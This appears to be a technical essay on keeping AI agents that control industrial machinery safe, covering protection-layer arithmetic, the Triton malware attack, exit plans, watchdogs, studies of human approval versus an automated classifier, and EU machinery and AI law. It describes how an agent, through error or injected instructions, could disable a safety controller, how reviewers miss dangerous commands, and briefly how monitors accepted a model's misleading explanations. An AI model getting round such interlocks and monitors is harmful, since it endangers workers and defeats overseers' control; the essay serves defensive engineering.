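IEC 61511 defines a protection layer as any independent mechanism that reduces risk by control, prevention or mitigation. It can be a relief valve, a safety controller, an emergency plan, or a vessel big enough to hold a spill. Because the layers are independent, an engineer can multiply their probabilities of failure to get the probability that they all fail.

Suppose an agent sends one command a year that would burst a vessel if nothing stopped it. The governor misses 1 in 10 such commands, the safety controller fails 1 time in 100, and so does the relief valve. The expected number of accidents is

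1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year,

or one in 100,000 years. None of the layers is exceptional. The controller only just reaches the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

IEC limits the credit for an ordinary control system to a risk reduction factor of less than 10, unless engineers design the system to the safety standard. The same reasoning applies to a governor on ordinary control equipment, so a plant couldn't assume that it misses fewer than 1 in 10 harmful commands, even if it stopped 99 of 100 in tests. IEC also points out that part of the control system may itself have caused the event, which would be the case if an agent sent a bad command.

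The standard also restricts what a plant may assume about the failures that start accidents. The plant may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. Nobody has evidence that would justify assuming a lower rate for an agent. If an agent makes 2,000 writes a day, even one harmful command a year means only 1 write in 730,000 is harmful, and a plant should have a reason to believe the agent is that reliable before assuming it.

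### One cause that defeats two layers

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the governor and the safety controller read the same pressure sensor, and it sticks at a low reading. Because the pressure seems low, the governor allows more heat and the safety controller leaves the heater on. Only the relief valve can still prevent an accident, so the expected number of accidents is 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year, a thousand times as many as before.

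That figure assumes that the shared fault is always present. A fault that is present only now and then still does a lot of damage to the calculation:

| Harmful commands that arrive while a shared fault disables both layers | Accidents per year | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.00002 | 50,000 years |
| 1 in 100 | 0.00011 | 9,100 years |
| 1 in 10 | 0.00101 | 990 years |
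| All | 0.01 | 100 years |

A shared fault present for a thousandth of the time, or under nine hours a year, is therefore enough to double the accident rate. Improving the governor from 1 miss in 10 to 1 in 1,000 wouldn't prevent the accidents this fault causes. Once the layers are reasonably good, an engineer usually gains more from separating them than from improving any one of them.

IEC requires plants to assess common-cause failures, and its contents list for the second edition of its standard still includes a clause on them. In one of its examples, which involves no electronics, the same dirt can plug both a relief valve and the pipe to a pressure sensor, so two layers that seem to have nothing in common fail together.

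For an agent, the worst shared cause is the agent itself. If it can write to the safety controller, a single mistake or a single injected instruction can send the harmful command and disable the layer that should stop it. The design rule follows from the arithmetic:

- The agent has no write path to the safety controller, including any path through the engineering workstation, the governor or a shared login.
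- The safety controller has its own sensors. IEC does allow some sharing with the control system, but only if a failure in the control system can't compromise the safety function.
- It has its own power supply, and losing that supply leads to the safe state.
- It has its own network, or none. Data can leave through a one-way link, so the agent can still learn that a safety function has acted.

IEC's test for independence is useful for checking this list. It requires that neither a failure of the ordinary functions nor programming access to their software can cause a dangerous failure of the safety function. A plant should pay particular attention to programming access, because an agent that writes code has a lot of it.

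An agent can also write to the safety controller indirectly, through a person. If the agent maintains the spreadsheet of trip limits that an engineer loads into the controller each spring, its edits can reach the controller at the next load. The engineer should take the limits from the hazard analysis instead.

A separate safety system costs money, and its sensors need their own calibration. Operators also like to see its readings on their normal screens. Dragos reports that many plants put the safety and control systems on one control network, partly to save on wiring and support.

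### Triton

In 2017, attackers exploited such a connection at a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they moved from the plant's office network through its operational network to the safety controllers, where they installed malware known as Triton or Trisis. The FBI attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute.

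A US indictment, summarized in the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, alleges that the attackers meant the safety system to run unsafely while appearing normal. That would have been worse than switching it off, because operators would have kept relying on it. However, the malware had bugs, and several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into its safe state. According to the indictment, there were two automatic emergency shutdowns. Investigators found the malware while looking into a shutdown.

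The plant's controllers also had a physical safeguard against this, a key switch that prevents anyone from changing the program arbitrarily while the key is in the "run" position. Dragos found that staff had left the key in the "program" position while the plant was operating. Turning it to "run" would have taken a few seconds and made the attack much less likely to succeed.

The voting processors did not protect against attackers who could change the program on all three. The controllers did protect the plant by shutting down when they detected something wrong, though it was partly luck that the malware triggered the shutdown. Dragos doubts that an attacker could easily have turned control of the safety system into physical damage, because that requires detailed knowledge of the process, and plants have other layers of protection.

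These attackers did not use an AI agent, but an agent with a shell on a shared control network would start much closer to the safety controller than they did. The FBI recommends isolated networks for safety systems, engineering workstations that connect to nothing else, locked cabinets, regular checks of the keys, and an alarm on the operator's screen whenever a key is in the "program" position. Functional-safety standards don't replace this advice. The draft of the new IEC 61508 that BSI published explicitly excludes precautions against unauthorized people.

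### An agent that keeps setting off the safeguards

The layer calculation used a rate of one harmful command a year. If an agent makes 2,000 writes a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful, it sends 73 harmful commands a year. If the governor misses 1 in 10 of those, about seven a year reach a safety controller whose rating is based on one or fewer.

Multiplying gives the wrong answer in this case. With 7.3 harmful commands a year and a failure chance of 0.01, it would give 0.073 commands a year getting past the controller to the relief valve. But the safety function in the earlier example fails dangerously only 0.02 times a year, and it can't let anything through while it works. IEC notes that when a plant needs a function more than once a year, hazardous events can't be more frequent than the function's dangerous failures, and it recommends using the hourly figures. With the relief valve behind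 the controller, there would be at most 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 accidents a year, which is 20 times the original figure for 73 times as many harmful commands.

The limit holds only if somebody repairs the controller as soon as its failure shows. If the relief valve lifts, the pressure drops and the shift carries on without a repair, the controller stays broken until the next annual test. The relief valve has to handle every harmful command in the meantime, so on average it has to act 0.073 times a year after all. A relief valve that has lifted may also not close tightly again, and a bursting disc, which does the same job with a thin sheet of metal, works only once.

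The students in Chicago are a good model of a busy agent. Their unusual entries kept tripping the Therac-20's protection and blowing fuses, which the staff treated as a nuisance for years. The blown fuses were evidence of a fatal bug, but the center's physicist realized this only after the deaths in Tyler.

A plant can avoid repeating this by withdrawing the agent's authority whenever a safety function acts and restoring it only after a person has found the cause. This keeps the number of demands close to the number assumed in the rating, and means each demand is treated as a report of a fault. The plant will also lose production, sometimes because of a false alarm, which gives it an incentive to improve the governor.

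### Taking authority away without causing an accident

Withdrawing an agent's authority halfway through a job can be dangerous, for example when a robot is holding a hot casting over a walkway. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, points out that physical actions aren't atomic, meaning they can stop halfway, and that stopping there can create new risks. IEC makes a similar point about process plants, where a process may have to pass through several intermediate safe states, some of which are safe only while something continues to control them.

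The plant therefore needs a planned exit for each stage of the work. Suppose an agent runs batches in a stirred reactor, where operators slowly add an ingredient that gives off heat as it reacts:

| Stage when the agent loses authority | What switching everything off would do | Planned exit |
|---|---|---|
| Filling with solvent | Leave a half-full vessel, which is harmless | Close the valves and hold |
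| Adding the ingredient | Let the ingredient collect unmixed, after which it may react all at once | Stop adding it, but keep stirring and cooling |
| Finishing the reaction | Let the temperature rise without cooling | Keep stirring and cooling until the reaction ends |
| Emptying the vessel | Let the product set hard in the pipes | Finish emptying, then flush the pipes |

The PLC has to carry out the exit by running a program that engineers have already tested, because the agent may have stopped responding, be making errors or be under an attacker's control. Many plants already have parts of such a program. Gill-Lakhowal lists PackML (a standard set of states for packaging machines), ISA-88 (a standard for batch processes) and the positions that valves take when they lose power. He warns that plants should check what these cover. They mostly deal with faults and hazards, but a machine may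 be working perfectly when its agent loses authority.

He suggests testing the exits by withdrawing authority at random moments and comparing the result with the plan. This is a good start, but it can miss short stages. If a ten-minute job includes six seconds in which a stop is dangerous, 100 random tests have a 37% chance of missing those six seconds. An engineer should also withdraw authority deliberately at the start, middle and end of each stage, first in simulation. The tests should record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the actuator, because revoking a key does not stop a command that has already left the queue.

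An agent needs a watchdog in case it stops responding. A watchdog is a timer that acts unless something resets it regularly. In a safety controller, the software resets a separate hardware timer. If the software hangs, the timer runs out and can switch off a group of outputs. The same method works for an agent, but with a longer time limit. A language model may take seconds to answer, so a limit of 50 milliseconds would trip constantly.

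The signal that resets the timer should show that the agent is working, because a background program can send "still alive" every second while the agent is stuck in a loop. It is better to give each setpoint an expiry time. If an agent sets a furnace to 190 °C for ten minutes and doesn't renew the request, the PLC returns to a setpoint that engineers have approved for unattended running, slowly enough not to damage the furnace. On the bottling line, the last accepted fill volume remains suitable as long as the bottles stay the same, so the PLC doesn't need to act if the agent stops sending requests.

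### Hazards the designers didn't foresee

An interlock protects only against hazards that its designers anticipated. For example, a light curtain in front of a press does not protect a person who has climbed in from behind. Agents may find such gaps more often than operators do, because they try combinations of actions that no operator would.

The IEC asks designers to identify states that are safe individually but hazardous together, including states of different machines. For example, many vessels may relieve pressure into the same flare, the stack that burns off waste gas. An operator who misreads a limit would probably overheat one vessel, but an agent that supervises ten could repeat the mistake on all of them within a minute. Every relief valve would open as designed, and the flare could be too small for the combined flow. The governor should therefore limit how many units an agent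 may change at once, a simple rule that few hazard analyses would have needed before.

Interlocks also protect people much better than they protect products. The sputtering machine in Haining coated an empty holder even though every interlock was satisfied. A plant can add protection for expensive equipment, such as a vibration switch that stops a spindle before it breaks, but no switch can detect that a perfume has the wrong scent. To protect quality, a plant needs inspection, small first batches and limits on how much a recipe can change in one step.

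Staff also bypass interlocks by taping a magnet to a door switch or wiring around a light curtain, typically because the guard slows the work or blocks their view of a jam. The key left in the "program" position before the Triton attack was a similar lapse. Even occasional bypassing invalidates the layer calculation. A guard function that fails 1 time in 200 falls within SIL 2, but if staff bypass it a tenth of the time, it fails to protect them in more than 1 case in 10, which is too often even for SIL 1.

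An agent can make people more likely to bypass an interlock without touching the interlock itself. If its commands cause ten nuisance stops a week, somebody will eventually use tape to defeat the interlock. Punishing that person helps less than removing the reason for the bypass, for example by providing a setup mode in which the machine moves slowly with the guard open while the operator holds down a switch. The agent should have no authority in that mode.

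Some bypasses are legitimate, such as those for testing a safety function while the plant runs. IEC calls for the specification to state how staff clear them, and mentions an alarm while one is active. The governor can use the same signal, and refuse all of the agent's commands to a machine while a safeguard is bypassed or a safety controller's key is in the "program" position. The governor can't detect a magnet that holds a door switch closed, because the signal is the same as for a closed door, so someone has to check the switch in person.

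## Human approval and official rules

The main argument for human approval is that people know things about a plant that no sensor measures. Someone at the machine can spot a magnet taped to a door switch, or a missing plasma, as Penkov did in Haining. An operator may also know that an electrician is working behind the press.

The other argument for human approval is that a company can hold an employee responsible for deciding whether to start a batch that can't be stopped halfway, in a way that it can't with a model. CISA likewise regards people as ultimately responsible for functional safety. But making operators responsible for a decision doesn't ensure that they read what they approve. If an operator has to approve 300 requests a shift, the approvals may do little more than establish who is to blame when something goes wrong.

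### How often people catch a dangerous request

The best recent data on human approval come from programming. Claude Code traditionally asked its user before running a command, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the inattention caused by these requests "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of inattention, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% of them were harmless.

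A controlled experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, one request on the screen changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%). They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

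Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews each action. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%), barely more than the classifier alone. If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116.

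A reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful commands reduces the number that get through by a factor of only 1.16. If an engineer counted that reviewer as a protection layer with a factor of 10, the actual accident rate would be almost nine times the estimate.

Plant operators may do better than these testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, because someone standing beside a press has good reason to look. But the test command was obviously dangerous, and a wrong speed within the permitted range is much harder to spot. Anthropic also published the study to justify a change to its own product. Its data from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded these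 sessions, and people who choose different modes may do different work.

Users also get around approval requests, much as machine operators defeat a door interlock by putting a magnet on its switch. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's judgment, matters for human approval because an agent's request is itself a recommendation, and one that is usually right. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor simulated flight instruments, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it missed the event about 40% of the time, while students without the aid almost never missed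 it.

An agent that asks for approval during an alarm flood gives operators even more to deal with. Before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms in 11 minutes. The governor should hold back the agent's routine requests while many alarms are active, and let them expire if nobody has time to review them.

### Which requests deserve a person

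Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. This suggests that people read the plans, although some rejections surely reflect a preference for a different approach rather than a danger caught. A plant can therefore ask people to approve a few substantial decisions, as the Advanced Light Source does with its experiment plans.

People may not have time to review every write an agent makes. If an agent makes 2,000 writes a day and a person spends 20 seconds on each, the reviews take about 11 hours. Sending people only suspicious writes can still leave them reviewing mostly false alarms. If a filter flags 4% of harmless writes and one write in 10,000 is harmful, the person sees at most one harmful write for every 400 false alarms. For this reason, CISA advises plants to compare an AI system's false alarms with its true ones.

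The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from other countries, recommends that designers or operators decide when an action needs approval, and that they never leave this to the agent. It also recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. For machines, the time available matters just as much:

| Request | What could go wrong | Can the plant undo it? | Time to decide | Who should decide |
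|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the fill volume from 506 to 502 milliliters | A few underfilled bottles | Yes, from the next bottle on | Minutes | The governor |
| Start a batch with a new recipe | A ruined batch | No | Minutes to hours | A person who has read the recipe |
| Install a changed PLC program | An injury, if the program contains a safety limit | The program, but not the injury | Hours | A person, after proofs and simulation |
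| Restart a line after someone has cleared a jam | An injury | No | As long as it takes | A person at the machine |
| Brake an axis that is heading for its end stop | A wrecked machine | No | Under a second | The governor, with the interlocks behind it |

Human approval is most useful for decisions that are rare, serious and slow enough to leave time for review. An approval screen would not protect the axis, because the axis would hit the stop before anyone could read the request and respond.

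The approval screen should show the operator's original instruction next to the value the agent wants to write, so that a sign error is easy to see. It should also show the current value, the machine's state from a source the agent can't edit, the age of each reading, and what will happen if the approver refuses. The agent's own explanation should go below all this, because a tired operator could accept it as easily as some of Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's explanations.

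Where approval depends on knowledge of the site, the approver should have to check the site in person. A restart button beside the guard is better than one in an office, because the person pressing it can see whether somebody has left a tool on the belt. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including vibration readings and their own senses. It also warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, which they will need when the agent is unavailable.

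A plant can test how well its approvers catch dangerous requests, as Anthropic did with its testers, by occasionally inserting one that can't reach the machine. If a shift catches only one in seven, the plant knows how little it can rely on approvals and can reduce the number of requests that need them. Staff should be told that such tests happen, or they will see the first one as a trap.

Human approval is still useful. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even with auto mode on. The study is an argument against requiring people to approve every action.

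### Voluntary guidance from governments

CISA's guidance of December 2025, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, is the most relevant official document for a plant. Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because they are not reliable enough, as they can generate plausible but false data.

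An agent that only requests a fill volume doesn't make safety decisions in the ordinary sense, although the guidance doesn't define "safety decisions". A more directly applicable recommendation is to limit AI's active control of OT unless a human is in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. CISA warns that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice them.

"In the loop" could mean approving every write or just being able to step in. The "intervention points" in the guidance, which are triggered by safety thresholds, other sensors or changes of state, fit the second reading. In a summary, the NSA (2025) asks for a human in the loop only for critical decisions. This narrower version is the better one to follow because people review long series of requests badly.

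The guidance asks for outward data flows and a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. It also asks plants to set the thresholds for that fallback in advance, for example a level of accuracy below which they stop using the agent. It recommends that the log record AI actions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. An agent that acts under a user's login, as Lightfall's does, would need an additional label to meet this recommendation. Without one, an investigator couldn't tell whether the operator or the agent had moved the motor.

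All of this is voluntary. The document states that it creates no requirements and doesn't override existing law.

The Australian guidance on agents followed in May 2026, from six agencies in five countries. It is stricter about where to use agents, recommending them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never with broad or unrestricted access. The guidance concerns IT environments and refers readers to the December document for governance in OT. It therefore doesn't settle what counts as low risk on a machine with working interlocks, although a literal reading would rule out an agent that runs a furnace, however good its governor is.

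Some of its advice transfers well. Agents shouldn't be able to change their own permissions or write to their logs, and a person should review any request to delete log records. It also recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard analysis method that Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25, helped develop. Analysts use it to look for accidents that arise from interactions between parts that each work as designed, like the gripper and the lift in PLCWorld.

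Two later Australian recommendations differ on how much people should approve. On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. On August 11, it recommended more generally that a person review, approve and monitor agents' actions (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). If a plant applied the August advice to every write, operators would soon approve requests without reading them.

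### What the Machinery Regulation covers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, is binding law for machines that companies sell in the EU or build for their own use. It applies from January 20, 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Some older articles give January 14 because the first published text miscalculated its dates, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The regulation excludes machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories.

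It defines a safety function as one that carries out a protective measure against a risk, and whose failure could increase that risk. The door switch on a press performs such a function, but an agent that adjusts the fill volume does not. Software counts as a "safety component" if a company sells it separately to perform a safety function and its failure would endanger people. So a company that sells a governor for protecting workers is probably selling a safety component, while the company that sells the agent probably isn't. This is sensible, because people rely on the governor for their safety.

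In *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, Mahler (2024) considers the treatment of robot autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour" a central feature of the regulation. The regulation's strictest procedure requires an outside body to assess machine-learning systems that have such behavior and ensure safety functions. An agent that has no part in safety functions avoids that procedure.

A broader requirement may still apply to the agent. Control systems with self-evolving behavior and varying levels of autonomy must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. A manufacturer that builds an agent into a machine's control system would have to consider this even if separate interlocks protect the workers. But the regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". A language model with fixed weights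 doesn't evolve in the usual sense, but an agent that saves notes and revises its own recipes may behave differently from week to week.

Many plants will connect an agent to a machine they already own. If this counts as a "substantial modification", whoever makes it takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. The change can be purely digital, but it must be one the manufacturer didn't plan for, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also require new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or else extra measures for the machine's stability or strength.

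Connecting an agent that can request fill volumes of 500 to 510 milliliters on the bottling line meets none of these conditions. But if an agent can start a robot that previously moved only when an operator pressed a button beside it, someone may now be within the robot's reach when it starts. If the plant has to add a light curtain and change the safety controller's program, the connection is probably a substantial modification.

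The regulation also requires that the information needed to control a machine, including any on an approval screen, be easy to understand and not overload the operator. A manufacturer whose agent asks for approval every few seconds could have trouble meeting that requirement.

### The AI Act after the July amendment

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk, which can include safety components of regulated products. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed how the Act treats machines.

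It first clarified the term "safety component", so that a component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. The accompanying explanation excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance. An agent that reduces overfilling fits this exclusion.

But a component also qualifies as a safety component if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. An agent's legal status may therefore depend on the machine's interlocks. A malfunctioning agent endangers nobody if hard-wired guards stop every harmful movement. But if the only speed limit is in a PLC program that the agent can rewrite, a malfunction could injure someone, and the agent may be a safety component even if its maker sold it as an optimizer. Courts haven't yet settled how this test fits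 with the exclusion, and the definition could be broader still if "property" includes the machine itself.

The amendment also moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so most of the Act's duties no longer apply to it directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements must apply by August 2, 2028. The oversight rule mentions automation bias by name and calls for the people in charge to remain aware of it. The testers' results suggest that awareness won't be enough unless those people also have fewer requests to review.

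| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| January 20, 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in the AI Act itself, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, and by this date the new AI requirements for machinery |

Industry welcomed the move. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement by a technology trade association, estimates that a typical small or medium-sized company that would otherwise have faced two assessments will save up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI increasingly does the work of mechanical safeguards, so its failure can kill. The amendment partly answers this objection by requiring the Commission to keep protection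 consistent with the AI Act, but whether the Commission succeeds depends on requirements it has yet to adopt.

Until standards written specifically for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can show compliance for high-risk AI by following recognized standards under the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised in May that, without such standards, manufacturers must still assess risks against current technical standards and consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

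### An agent that only sends commands

These rules give different results depending on what protects people from the agent. The following readings are plausible, but no court has tested them:

| Arrangement | Machinery Regulation | AI Act's definition |
|---|---|---|
| An agent adjusts the fill volume, and hard-wired guards protect people | No safety function | Probably not a safety component |
| An agent sets a press's speed and can rewrite the only speed limit | No intended safety function, but adding the agent may be a substantial modification | Possibly a safety component, because its failure endangers people |
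| A company sells a governor of fixed rules to protect workers | Probably a safety component | Probably not AI, so outside the Act |
| A language model decides whether a press may restart | A safety function | A safety component |

The last arrangement is also the one CISA's guidance advises against. The second arrangement deserves the most attention from plant owners, because they could create it by accident if they give an optimizing agent access to the engineering workstation. Putting the speed limit where the agent can't change it is both the legal and the technical remedy.

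International standards are less developed. CISA noted in December 2025 that existing AI standards mostly concern IT. The 2024 ISO/IEC technical report on AI and functional safety does include categories that fit AI agents controlling machinery. One covers AI that isn't part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the function has to act. Another covers AI that designers have separated well enough from the safety function that it can't affect it. The report only offers guidance, but the planned ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to set requirements.

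An agent whose commands trip the safety controller several times a year belongs in the first category, not the second, even if it has no connection to the controller. The engineer has to count those trips as demands in the safety calculation.
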